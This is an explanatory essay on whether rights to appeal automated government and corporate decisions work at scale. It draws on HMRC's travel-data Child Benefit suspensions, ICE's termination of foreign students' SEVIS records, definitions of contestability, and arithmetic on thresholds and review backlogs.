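# Appeals against automated decisions made at scale

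## Automated decisions and the right to appeal them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines, by applying a rule or model to data. Public agencies use them to pay or stop benefits, banks to grant or refuse loans, and employers to screen job applications. An adverse decision denies, removes or restricts something the person wanted or had. Lawmakers in many countries have given people a right to challenge adverse automated decisions, usually before a human. They borrowed the idea from procedures designed for officials who decided one file at a time, and it is unclear whether it still works when an agency can process thousands in a week.

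### One case, from data to remedy

Ruth is an invented claimant caught by a real process that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, ran in the autumn of 2025. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public auditor, reconstructs that process. Ruth lives in Belfast with two children and receives Child Benefit, worth £44.95 a week at 2026-27 rates. In the summer she flies from Belfast to Spain, then comes home through Dublin and drives north across the land border.

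The Home Office compares a list of claimants with airline passenger records and returns the names of those who seem to have left the country. Ruth's name is among them because the records show her flying out and never flying back. HMRC stops her payments at once and writes to ask for proof that she lives in the United Kingdom. Because she travelled within the European Economic Area, she gets a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. She has a month to send return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from her doctor. If she does not answer, HMRC terminates the claim. If she answers and HMRC is not persuaded, it ends her eligibility, and she can ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which HMRC looks at the decision again. After that she can appeal. If she wins at any stage, HMRC restores the payments and backdates them.

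Time to correction is the time between a wrong decision taking effect and its reversal in practice. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took, on average, to reinstate a payment. The delay would hurt Ruth less if her challenge had suspensive effect, meaning that an adverse decision does not take effect while an appeal is pending. An appeal is also worth little without human review, which is reconsideration by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

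HMRC made a system error in Ruth's case, meaning a mistake in the rule, model or data source that recurs in every case of the same kind. The matching used only flight data, so anyone who flew out and came back by road or ferry could look like an emigrant. An individual error, such as a wrong date in a file, affects only one case, and nothing in Ruth's file is wrong. The system error goes back to the deployment decision, which is the choice to put a system into use with a given rule, data source, threshold and default action (here, to suspend first and ask afterwards). Paying Ruth therefore does nothing for the next person who flies out and drives home, whereas a group remedy would correct the error for everyone affected, whether or not they appealed.

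HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave later figures in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. By late July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and confirmed that some 14,400 of those claimants, or 61%, had been eligible all along. By the end of April only around 300 people had asked for a mandatory reconsideration. The appeal share, the fraction of adverse decisions that people appeal, depends heavily on what counts as the decision. The 300 requests amount to about 3% of the roughly 9,500 claimants whom HMRC then classed as ineligible, but little more than 1% of all the suspensions. Most people who had wrongly lost their payments got them back during the enquiry, without appealing, so a low appeal share does not show that a system rarely errs.

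The reversal rate is the fraction of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes all or part of the original decision. Marks does not give a reversal rate. But HMRC's count of ineligible claimants fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, once it began to include the results of reconsiderations, so a fair number of those who asked for one must have been right.

### Who or what decided

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff had suspended the payments, following guidance. Staff formally made each decision, but they had little to go on besides the travel match. HMRC had dropped an earlier check of payroll records because it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff it was using. Since most of the people suspended turned out to be eligible, it seems fair to say that the match largely determined the result.

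A fully automated decision takes effect without human review, as when an employer's software rejects an application that no one has read. In one way, such decisions are easier to appeal, because the appellant has only the software's output to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) limits its analysis to them for that reason. When an official makes the final decision, the appellant must also find out how the official used the software's recommendation, since people can misuse a good prediction or compensate for a bad one.

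Continuous scoring is even harder to appeal. A program recalculates a credit score or a fraud-risk score whenever new data arrive, and other people and programs consult it. Nobody sends a letter, so there is no date from which an appeal deadline could run. In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on government systems, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that people cannot contest such background tools unless they can tell that the tools affect them. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed the gap for credit scores by interpreting "decision" broadly, as Freiesleben, Meding and König note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026). Even a successful challenge may not last, because the program can flag the same person again the next time it processes the same data. According to Marks, HMRC is now proposing steps to keep claimants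 from being flagged again after they have been cleared.

### What appeals are for

The obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct a mistake. In the terms of *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a person who gets an error corrected turns a false negative into a true positive, which improves the quality of decisions. Someone who games the system, for example by lying about work experience, lowers it by turning a true negative into a false positive. Reviewers have to tell these cases apart, which is one reason review takes time.

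Appeals also serve people whose original decision was right. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls contestation "a credible second look" and justifies it with two older ideas. The psychologist Tom Tyler held that people accept decisions when they have had a voice and been treated neutrally and respectfully. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued that having to give reasons disciplines officials and gives a reviewer something to examine. The benefit of giving reasons depends on their being the real ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns against explanations written after the fact to discourage appeals, which it says officials can produce as easily as software can.

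Finally, appeals can show an institution where it is going wrong. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to watch the volume and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. But problems do not always show up in the official channel. At HMRC, weekly calls from claimants rose from 4% of active enquiries in mid-September 2025 to 13% two weeks later and 19% by early November. Formal complaints, which HMRC counted only for Child Benefit as a whole, did not rise, so an agency that watched only complaints would have missed the problem. An institution also learns little from a complaint if only the person handling it sees it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a municipal system in which complaints went to the caseworker already responsible for the file and, according to the documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. Staff there could have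 handled a recurring fault as a series of unrelated cases.

Experimental evidence suggests that job seekers value human re-review for more than correcting errors. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and asked which they would rather be judged by. They randomly varied whether each system offered human re-review after a rejection and whether it wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Offering re-review raised the chance that a respondent chose the system by about 16 percentage points. This effect was about as large at a 10% error rate as at 30%, whereas it should have grown with the error rate if people wanted re-review only to undo errors. Any change was within the 5 points either way that the researchers had set in advance as negligible,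 and within a stricter limit of 3 points.

The respondents were stating preferences about imaginary employers, and they learned nothing about how well the re-review worked. Still, their answers suggest that people may welcome an appeal for reasons that have little to do with whether it corrects errors. An institution could therefore run a popular appeals process that corrects almost nothing. An institution can also correct errors without giving anyone a hearing, as HMRC did in November 2025 when it automatically reinstated 5,327 payments after checking payroll records.

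### Explanation and recourse

Explanation is one of two things that often pass for a right to contest. According to *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), an explanation answers "Why this decision?", while contestation addresses "Was it correct?" A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has an answer to the first question but no way to pursue the second. Likewise, Ruth knows that HMRC thinks she has moved abroad, but without the travel record she cannot see that its whole case is based on a missing flight.

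Stewart thinks contestation can fail in five ways, and lack of explanation is only the first. A person may have an explanation but no evidence with which to test it, evidence but no forum, a forum with no standards for success, or a successful challenge that leads to no remedy. In a survey of 168 legal cases, Stewart found that challengers with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without it in 1 of 11. This gap is weak evidence that access itself helped challengers win, because Stewart coded the cases alone and expects strong selection effects. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system, and those plaintiffs probably had stronger cases to begin with.

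The other is recourse, which is advice on what to change to succeed next time. A rejected applicant might learn that one more internship would have secured an interview. Unlike contestation, which starts from the possibility that a past decision was wrong, recourse assumes the decision was correct and deals only with future ones. For Ruth, recourse would be the advice to fly home next year, which would work but would not address whether the decision against her was wrong.

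Recourse and contestation also need different information, as Huang and Grote show with counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". A useful counterfactual for recourse concerns something the person can change, while one for contestation often concerns something she cannot change and the institution is not allowed to consider, such as race. Neither kind is well suited to revealing errors in the file. A mortgage applicant refused over a mistaken debt-to-income ratio would discover the mistake only if the bank happened to offer a counterfactual about that ratio. Showing her the file is easier and more reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly prove that common explanation methods, even combined with sound intuitions about how a model ought to behave, establish at most that the model errs somewhere near the person's case, so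 the decision about her could still be right.

### Formal definitions of contestability

Contestability ordinarily means the degree to which affected people can challenge a decision and get it changed. Several recent papers propose more exact definitions, but these differ.

Freiesleben and colleagues start from a fact that the institution cares about but cannot observe directly. In Ruth's case, let y be 1 if she has moved abroad and 0 if she has not. The normatively correct decision is to suspend only if y is 1. But the institution has only certain features x, such as flight records, which give a probability p(x) that y is 1. It chooses a threshold τ above which it is prepared to act and risk being wrong, so the epistemically correct decision is to suspend when p(x) is greater than τ. In practice, the institution relies on its own estimate of that probability and on the data it has on file,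 and either may be wrong. A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from what y requires, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what the true features warrant.

Ruth has not moved, so her suspension is normatively contestable. Whether it is epistemically contestable depends on τ and on which features count. About 39% of the closed cases proved ineligible, so suspending everyone on the list was consistent only with a threshold below roughly two in five. Now add a feature that HMRC already held, her address. Of 826 matched claimants in Northern Ireland, Marks reports, 82 were ineligible. That is one in ten. (HMRC let some people confirm their eligibility by telephone, so the true shares may be a little higher.)

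On this account, three kinds of evidence should lead an institution, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The first is evidence that the data on file are wrong, if the correct data would change the outcome. The second is overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the features that the system used, such as Ruth's school letter. The third is predictive multiplicity, which concerns models trained on data. Developers who retrain a model with different arbitrary settings can get one that performs equally well overall but decides some individual cases the other way. Suppose that 30 of 100 equally good models would approve a loan and 70 would refuse it. If the applicant's data are accurate and the bank has no reason to prefer one model, a model picked from the set has at least about a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.

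For Huang and Grote, a decision is contestable if the person is given information she can use to demand that the institution revoke it. The information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that warrants reversal. Huang and Grote also count discrimination among the grounds for contesting. Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections aside and hold the institution only to its own principles, so on their account Ruth could argue that she lives in Belfast but not that it is unfair to stop a family's money before asking.

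Both papers distinguish challenging a single decision from asking whether the system should be used at all. Huang and Grote call the second question justification and put the burden of proof for it on the institution, whereas a person contesting a decision has to find the error herself. Other papers do not make this distinction. Following the design researcher Kars Alfrink, *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes contestable systems as open and responsive to dispute throughout their lifecycle. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, go further and treat any explicit demand for accountability as contestation, including protests and lawsuits. Their examples include the British students who forced the government to withdraw an exam-grading algorithm. Under the narrow definitions, those students were disputing the system's justification,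 no matter how many individual grades they changed.

The disagreement extends beyond academics. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics principles and found agreement that contestability should protect individuals, but no agreement on what it consists of. The narrow definitions make clear what evidence an appellant needs, but they leave out most of what happened to Ruth after HMRC flagged her: the month's deadline, the 70 questions and the weeks without money.

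### Three questions about scale

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban have argued for an individual right to contest AI decisions. Whether such a right can work at scale depends first on review capacity, the number of appeals that reviewers can properly decide in a given period. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in one week in October 2025. Software can flag thousands of names as easily as fifty, but someone has to read each set of bank statements.

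Appeals may not reach the people whom an automated system has treated wrongly. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines property-tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, after the assessor adopted a new algorithm, and finds that both the use of appeals and the reductions won rise steeply with the value of the home. The appeals did not cancel the reform's gains in fairness, but they disproportionately helped owners of expensive homes, who seem less likely to need protection.

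Appeals may not correct the cause of wrong decisions. In March 2026 HMRC began to exclude Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland and to give everyone a month to reply before stopping payments. The National Audit Office attributes these changes to claimants' phone calls, press reports and pressure from MPs, and does not mention any appeal ruling as a cause.

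## The argument that deploying the system is the real decision

HMRC stopped suspending families like Ruth's because it changed its rule, and no appeal ruling seems to have prompted the change. Some legal scholars would have predicted this. They argue that an appeal against an automated decision usually challenges the wrong decision, because the one that matters is the institution's decision to use the system. Their argument has four premises.

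1. The deployer chooses the target (what the system should detect or predict), the data, the threshold and the default action.
2. These choices settle, near enough, how many people the system will refuse and which kinds of people they will be.
3. Each output only carries out the choices for one more person.
4. A reviewer who asks whether the output followed the rule therefore leaves the choices as they were.

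If all of this is right, the deployment decision is the real decision, and a right to appeal single outputs does not touch it.

Ruth's case fits this argument well. HMRC's target was emigration, its data were airline records, its threshold was one departure without a matching return, and its default was to stop the payments. A reviewer who asked only whether staff had followed the guidance would have had to say yes, because the records showed no flight home.

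### One score, two thresholds

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom are committing fraud. It buys a program that gives everyone a fraud score from 0 to 100, and it has to decide what score should trigger a suspension. At a threshold of 60, the program catches 90% of the fraudsters but flags 5% of the honest claimants. At 80, it catches 60% of the fraudsters and flags 1% of the honest claimants. These figures are invented, but an agency using any imperfect score has to choose between catching more fraudsters and flagging fewer honest people.

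| | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Fraudsters missed | 200 | 800 |
| Honest people flagged | 4,900 | 980 |
| Honest people as a share of all those flagged | 73% | 45% |

Whoever picks one of these thresholds at the agency decides whether 4,900 honest people lose their benefit or 980 do. The lower threshold catches 600 more fraudsters but also takes the benefit from 3,920 more honest people, or about 6.5 for each extra fraudster. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how much the fraud costs and how badly a family copes without the money. A claimant cannot raise these questions by proving that she is honest. Her proof shows that the agency got her case wrong, but the agency could have expected thousands of such errors when it chose 60.

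If one in ten of the honest people appeals and every appeal succeeds, which is a very generous assumption, the agency with the threshold of 60 clears 490 people and leaves 4,410 wrongly suspended. That is four and a half times as many as the threshold of 80 would have wrongly suspended with no appeals process. For appeals to make up the difference, 80% of wrongly flagged people (1 − 980/4,900) would have to appeal and win. At HMRC, formal requests for reconsideration came to about 3% of the refusals.

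The choice of data affects which honest claimants are wrongly flagged. Suppose 10,000 of the 98,000 honest claimants do seasonal work and the program treats irregular income as a sign of fraud. At the threshold of 60, it might flag 20% of the seasonal workers, which is 2,000 people, and 3.3% of everyone else, which is about 2,900. The total is the same as before, but seasonal workers now make up two-fifths of those wrongly flagged, though they are only a tenth of the honest claimants.

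The agency's default action determines how much a flag harms them. If the agency writes first and suspends payments only to those who cannot answer, most of the 4,900 spend an evening on paperwork instead of losing several weeks' income. HMRC adopted this kind of default in March 2026, when it gave everyone a month to reply.

### From caseworkers to system designers

The idea that power moves to whoever sets up the system is older than today's machine learning. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis looked at how the Netherlands administered student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once met the public and used their own judgement. Later they typed answers into a screen that guided them to a result. Finally the computer decided ordinary cases alone, and the remaining staff mostly designed the system, maintained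 it or answered questions about it. Bovens and Zouridis thought discretion still existed, because someone had to turn the words of a statute into conditions a computer could test, and each such translation settled thousands of cases at once.

The American law professor Danielle Citron explained why the usual legal safeguards miss the people who do this work. In US law, an agency that makes a general rule normally has to publish a draft and take public comments, while an agency that applies a rule to someone has to give that person notice and often a hearing. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that software blurs the line between making rules and applying them, because programmers who translate a policy into code inevitably change it. They make new rules without publishing them for comment, and the claimant's hearing comes later and concerns only her own case. In Colorado's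 benefits system, one of Citron's main examples, programmers had written in more than 900 incorrect rules. Even if a claimant won her hearing, the faulty rule could still be applied to later claimants.

On social media the volumes are far larger. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, objected to treating a platform's removal of posts as a long series of small trials. She argued that companies remove posts so fast and in such numbers that no one can understand the activity by adding up individual judgments, and that laws giving users ever more rights of appeal therefore produce "accountability theatre". She wanted regulators to look at the choices that companies make "upstream of any individual case". Ari Waldman, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell, wrote that a moderator can restore a post without fixing the faults in training and institutional design.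 He liked Douek's proposal but warned that companies can treat audits as a formality as easily as they can appeals.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that an aggregate pattern can be harmful even when people can contest every decision in it. A welfare system might slightly disadvantage one group in each of a million assessments. Even if every assessment were open to appeal and every appeal got a fair answer, the pattern could go unnoticed. The seasonal workers are in this position. Any of them can show that she is honest and get her money back, but her file does not show that seasonal workers account for two-fifths of the mistakes.

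Sometimes there may be no single decision worth contesting. Engin and colleagues give the example of a platform's moderation and ranking of posts, where one removal rarely matters much but millions can narrow what a society is able to discuss. They conclude that someone has to monitor the decisions as a whole and have the power to correct them, and they concede that institutions able to do this are at an early stage. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it establishes that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

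The deployment argument has difficulty with systems that change after they go live. Engin and colleagues mention predictive policing systems that keep recalibrating on their own outputs, so that enforcement can concentrate in the same places year after year without anyone having chosen this at deployment. They describe deployment as the start of an institution's responsibility, since retraining and new uses can change a system in ways nobody foresaw. A defender of the deployment argument can accept this, but she then has to count each later decision to keep the system running as part of the decision to deploy it.

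### 1.3 million students and a police database

A case from the spring of 2025 illustrates nearly every part of this argument. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the US Department of Homeland Security, keeps records on foreign students in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS). Universities treat SEVIS as the definitive record of whether a student has legal status. ICE checked the students against the National Crime Information Center, a police database, and closed the SEVIS records of several thousand who appeared in it.

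The fullest account of the process comes from an April 29, 2025, hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Andre Watson, a senior official, told Judge Ana Reyes that 10 to 20 federal employees, helped by contractors, had run the names of just under 1.3 million students in batches over two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 hits. After checking that the two records in each hit belonged to the same person, they had just over 6,400 names left, about 0.5% of the students, which they sent to the State Department in daily spreadsheets. The State Department revoked more than 3,000 visas and returned all the names. ICE then closed records based on those lists.

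Estimates of the total differ. A government witness in a related case, *Bushireddy v. Lyons* in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, put it at about 5,500 between January and early May, while the magazine Reason reported about 4,700. In all of 2024, the office that runs SEVIS had initiated about six closures.

Watson testified that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. Judge Reyes plainly did not believe that anyone had considered whether a given student should lose his record, and the emails support her. At 4:58 p.m. on April 1, Watson sent the State Department a batch of 735 names. The department replied at 3:35 the next day, asking ICE to close the records of the students who had no valid visa and asking separately how to prioritise revoking the visas of the others. Fifteen minutes later, an ICE division chief ordered staff to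 close the records of everyone on the list.

Akshar Patel was among the students flagged by the database match. Police had cited him for reckless driving, which according to the judge meant only that he was speeding, and his file was marked "case dismissed". He had already disclosed the citation to the government at least twice. According to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, it is still unclear whether case-by-case review spared any students. The broadcaster KION reported that the only individual review was a check that the names matched. So people handled the records, but the database match seems to have largely determined the outcome, much as the flight match did at HMRC.

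The match was a poor test of whether a student had broken the terms of her stay. The police database includes people who were arrested but not convicted, and even missing persons. Under the regulations, a student's criminal record ends her status if it includes a conviction for a violent crime that carries more than a year in prison. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate, lost her student record over a 2023 shoplifting charge, although her entry in the spreadsheet included the word "DISMISSED".

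After the lawsuits began, the government checked whether each student was really the person in the police database. It found 23 false matches and corrected them. This review tested only whether the output had followed the rule, so it could not help Patel or Bushireddy, whom the government had identified correctly.

The way staff closed records resembles Citron's examples. They had to pick a reason from a drop-down menu, and for Patel they picked a failure to maintain status, a category that gives students no grace period. The government's lawyer admitted that this was the wrong description. He had no first-hand knowledge, but guessed that staff had used it because no other option had a box for entering the police record. If he was right, what students learned about their right to stay depended partly on the layout of a form.

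### What the lawsuits reached

Students quickly sued. By the day of the hearing, a lawyer for some 125 of them thought there were about 60 cases with hundreds of plaintiffs. He knew of no client who had received a warning. Bushireddy lost her record on April 4, sued on April 11 and won an emergency order on April 21. As courts issued more such orders, ICE backed down. It began restoring records on April 25 and eventually reinstated everyone caught in the initiative, including people who had not sued.

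Rulings on the law took much longer. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan decided *Bushireddy v. Lyons* in March 2026 and held that ICE had acted arbitrarily. She had to reject two government arguments about where the decision lay. The first was that closing a record did not end a student's legal status, so there was no final decision for a court to review. But the government's own website told students in Bushireddy's category to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. The second was that Bushireddy should have sought a correction under the Privacy Act, which lets people fix mistakes in government files. That would have turned a system error into an individual one. The judge replied that foreign students like Bushireddy cannot sue under that act, and that in any case her complaint was about what ICE had done with an accurate file.

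The same court also ruled for another student in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), more than a year after the closures. In California, Judge Jeffrey White had issued a nationwide injunction in May 2025 on the ground that the initiative affected "similarly situated" students everywhere, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025). The government appealed but moved to drop the appeal in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *S.Y. v. Noem*.

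Three weeks after Bushireddy lost her record, people complaining about their own cases had brought the whole programme to a halt, which counts against the view that individual challenges cannot affect a deployment decision. ICE had already backed down for everybody by the time Judge Reyes told the lawyers that she was trying very hard not to block an entire policy and wanted only to help one person.

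But the students had advantages that most appellants lack. Federal judges reviewed their cases and could consider whether the rule itself was lawful, not only whether staff had applied it. The students also had universities to alert them and, in many cases, money for lawyers. Judge Sooknanan remarked that many similar stories had surely gone untold because only students with means could sue. Even for those who sued, no court could review the revocation of a visa, and the State Department, as AIP notes, declined to restore the visas it had revoked because of the initiative. A student with a restored record but no visa can stay in the country, but she may not be able to return if she leaves.

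### The case for keeping individual appeals

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for an individual right to contest decisions "in addition" to the checks on whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments, that American proposals for regulating AI concentrated on at the time. They considered the right to challenge a decision that seriously affects you a basic part of the rule of law, and thought a system's good average performance does not remove it. They did not think scale rules it out either, and looked for workable designs in existing procedures, such as the American law that lets cardholders dispute a charge.

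The threshold example also supports them. Even if the agency chooses a threshold of 80 after public consultation and a faultless audit, the program still flags 980 honest people, whom it cannot distinguish from the 1,200 fraudsters it flags. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the system, such as a payslip or a letter from an employer, and the claimant is the person most likely to have it. A good deployment decision reduces the need for appeals but cannot eliminate it. It also gives reviewers more time for each appeal, because the program flags 980 honest people instead of 4,900.

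In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a sharp 2023 reply to Douek's article, Klonick denies that scholars ever held the simple courtroom picture of moderation that Douek attacks. Douek drew that picture from eight works, including one by Klonick, who quotes passages from several of them to show that they describe moderation as a system of people, rules and automatic filters. Klonick seems to be right about much of this, but her complaint is about how Douek treats the literature, and it does not show that case-by-case review works.

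Her other objections are stronger. She argues that individual decisions are parts of the moderation system, and that nobody can understand a system while ignoring its parts. Klonick had found in earlier research that the automatic filters changed regularly in response to signals from human review, so single cases did affect the rule. She fears that if systems are set against cases, users will lose procedural rights that advocates fought hard to win. She also doubts that Douek's alternative avoids the charge of theatre, because annual plans and compliance reports can be performances too. Klonick cites research by Ethan Bernstein suggesting that people under closer observation may hide more.

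Yet Klonick grants Douek's central criticism. She writes that individual decisions are imperfect signals to the system and that, at scale, they often bring users too little, too late. She and Douek disagree much more about what to build around appeals than about what appeals achieve alone.

A much older objection is that general rules have always come before individual cases, with or without software. A parliament sets an age limit, for example, and a clerk applies it. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the US Supreme Court refused a hearing to a Denver property owner after Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule affects more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct say in it and have to rely on their power over those who make it. If the deployment argument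 made appeals against software pointless, it would also make appeals against the clerk pointless, which hardly anyone believes.

The pattern is old, but a clerk who meets an absurd result can stop and ask a supervisor, and a thousand clerks are unlikely to misread a statute in the same way. Software takes away the chance to stop and ask, as Australian officials did when they removed human review from the Robodebt notices. Holmes's answer also depends on people being able to find out what the rule is and who made it, but Watson testified that the Student Criminal Alien Initiative, as his staff called the database match, was not in writing anywhere. The students, as foreigners, also could not have voted anyone out of office over it.

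Finally, many errors are individual. Some honest claimants will have high fraud scores because a clerk typed an extra zero or because they share a name with someone else. Checking the output against the rule was the right remedy for the 23 students whom ICE had confused with other people. A hearing can also expose a bad rule if it comes early enough. Judge Reyes observed that if ICE had written to Patel before closing his record, he or his lawyers would have answered that he was in status, and none of this would have happened.

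### Which premises survive

Deployers choose the target, the data, the threshold and the default action, though rarely all in one place or at one time. ICE ran the database match, the State Department revoked visas, a division chief widened an order in 15 minutes, and someone picked a line from a menu. "The deployment decision" is shorthand for a series of choices by several people. Most of these choices are still about many people at once, as the argument requires.

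The strongest part of the argument is the claim that the choices made in deploying a system determine how many people it refuses, and which kinds. This is compatible with the positions of both Klonick and Kaminski and Urban. Closures rose from about six in a year to about 5,500 in a few months because the government started using a different list. Students' behaviour had not worsened on anything like that scale.

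However, not every output simply carries out the deployer's choices. Files contain mistakes that nobody chose, and even a carefully set threshold flags honest people whom the deployer would have wanted to spare.

A reviewer who may ask only whether the output followed the rule does leave the rule unexamined. That is a reason to widen the review, not to abolish it. An appeal can affect the decision to deploy the system if the reviewer may question the rule and the ruling binds the institution in other people's cases. Bushireddy's judge could question the rule, but her order protects only Bushireddy, while Judge White's injunction covered students across the country. A caseworker deciding whether Ruth's bank statements are good enough can neither question the rule nor bind the institution in other cases.

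## How decision volume, appeals and review capacity interact

Even a reviewer who has the authority to question the rule needs time to read the file. An agency can triple its automated refusals from one month to the next, but it cannot triple its reviewers without recruiting and training them. Refusals can therefore quickly outgrow the agency's capacity to review them.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

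The number of appeals in a month equals the number of decisions times the fraction that are adverse times the fraction of adverse decisions that people appeal. Review capacity equals the hours reviewers can spend on appeals that month divided by the hours one proper review takes. When more appeals arrive than reviewers can decide, the backlog grows by the difference.

In symbols, let D be the number of decisions a month, f the adverse fraction and s the appeal share. Let R be the number of reviewers, t the hours each of them has for appeals in a month, and h the hours per review. Then:

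- appeals per month: A = D × f × s
- capacity per month: C = (R × t) / h
- monthly growth of the backlog: A − C
- wait for someone who joins a backlog of B appeals: about B / C months

Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a month, 10% of them are adverse, and people appeal 10% of the adverse decisions. The agency then receives 10,000 appeals a month. If each appeal takes two hours and a reviewer has 120 hours a month for appeals, each reviewer can decide 60 a month, so the agency needs about 167 reviewers.

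Now the agency extends the software to more benefits and triples the volume, but keeps the same staff. Each month 30,000 appeals arrive and reviewers decide 10,000, so the backlog grows by 20,000 and the wait for a new appellant grows by two months. After a year, the backlog is 240,000 appeals and the wait is 24 months.

| | Appeals a month | Reviewers needed | Backlog after a year with 167 reviewers |
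|---|---|---|---|
| Original volume, 10% appeal | 10,000 | 167 | none |
| Triple volume, 10% appeal | 30,000 | 500 | 240,000 |
| Original volume, 50% appeal | 50,000 | 833 | 480,000 |

If the agency returns to its original volume after the bad year, its reviewers can just keep up with new appeals, so the backlog of 240,000 remains. To clear it within two years, the agency would have to double its review staff for that time. Even the figure of 167 is too low in practice, because appeals arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot carry over idle hours from a quiet month to a busy one.

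In the last row of the table, the agency still refuses 100,000 people a month, but half of them appeal instead of a tenth, so it needs about 833 reviewers. If everyone appealed, it would need about 1,667. Many appeals systems can decide appeals as fast as they arrive only because few people appeal. At HMRC, about 3% of refused claimants asked for a reconsideration. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, denied about 123 million claims in the 2015 fiscal year. Patients and providers also appealed 3% of those, according to a primer by HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services.

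When a letter clearly explains how to appeal, a larger share of people do, and everyone waits longer unless the institution has hired more reviewers. This gives the institution an incentive to send confusing letters, which keep the queue short. A short queue may therefore mean that reviewers are keeping up, or only that the people refused have given up.

### Harm before the first correction

Even if the agency hires enough reviewers to avoid a backlog, a system error will keep producing wrong decisions until someone corrects the system. If the error causes W wrongful decisions a month, and T months pass between the first of them and a ruling that makes the agency stop, then W × T people are harmed before the first correction.

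Suppose a faulty data source causes 2,000 of the agency's 100,000 monthly refusals. The first person affected takes a month to collect her documents and appeal. A reviewer takes another month to decide her case, identifies the fault and orders a correction, which programmers need a third month to make. By then the agency has wrongly refused 6,000 people, even though everyone has worked promptly. An office of caseworkers that made 20 such mistakes a month would have wrongly refused 60 people in the same time.

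With a 24-month queue, T rises from 3 months to 26 and the number harmed rises to 52,000. Extra reviewers can prevent much of this harm by shortening the queue, but they don't shorten the month the claimant spends on her documents or the month the programmers spend on the code. If the reviewer pays the claimant without fixing the data source, the number harmed keeps rising.

HMRC's travel checks were faster than this example. If the 5,240 enquiries it opened in one October week were typical, HMRC stopped the payments of about 3,200 eligible claimants in seven days and gave each of them a month to reply. No appeals body could have decided the first claimant's case in time to help the last claimant.

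### When reviewers run out of time

In the model so far, each review takes two hours, but an overloaded agency could shorten its reviews. With 30,000 appeals and 20,000 hours of review time, it could decide every appeal on time by spending 40 minutes on each. Its statistics would show no backlog, and an appellant would have trouble telling whether anyone had read her bank statements.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that when decisions far outrun people's capacity to check them, people must end up approving decisions they don't understand. They write about software development in which AI agents write code, automated tests check some of its properties, and a named engineer has to approve each change before the company uses it. Let G be the rate at which changes arrive for approval and H the rate at which an engineer can understand them. While G is no greater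 than H, the engineer can read the code. Once G exceeds some multiple τ of H, the engineer has too little time to understand each change and approves whatever has passed the tests. They call this ritual review.

They call the result a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision takes effect though no one had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They think adding automated tests makes this worse, because an engineer with no extra time will look at the test results instead of the code. The company's records will not show the change, since an approval looks the same whether or not the engineer understood what she approved.

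Romanchuk and Bondar present an argument without measurements. They do not estimate τ for any team, and their examples are schematic. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the organisation values speed over careful checking. Its weakest step seems to be the claim that review collapses at a threshold instead of getting gradually worse. An engineer with too many changes to review could still read one in five properly, or catch the obvious mistakes in all of them, and the argument does not rule this out.

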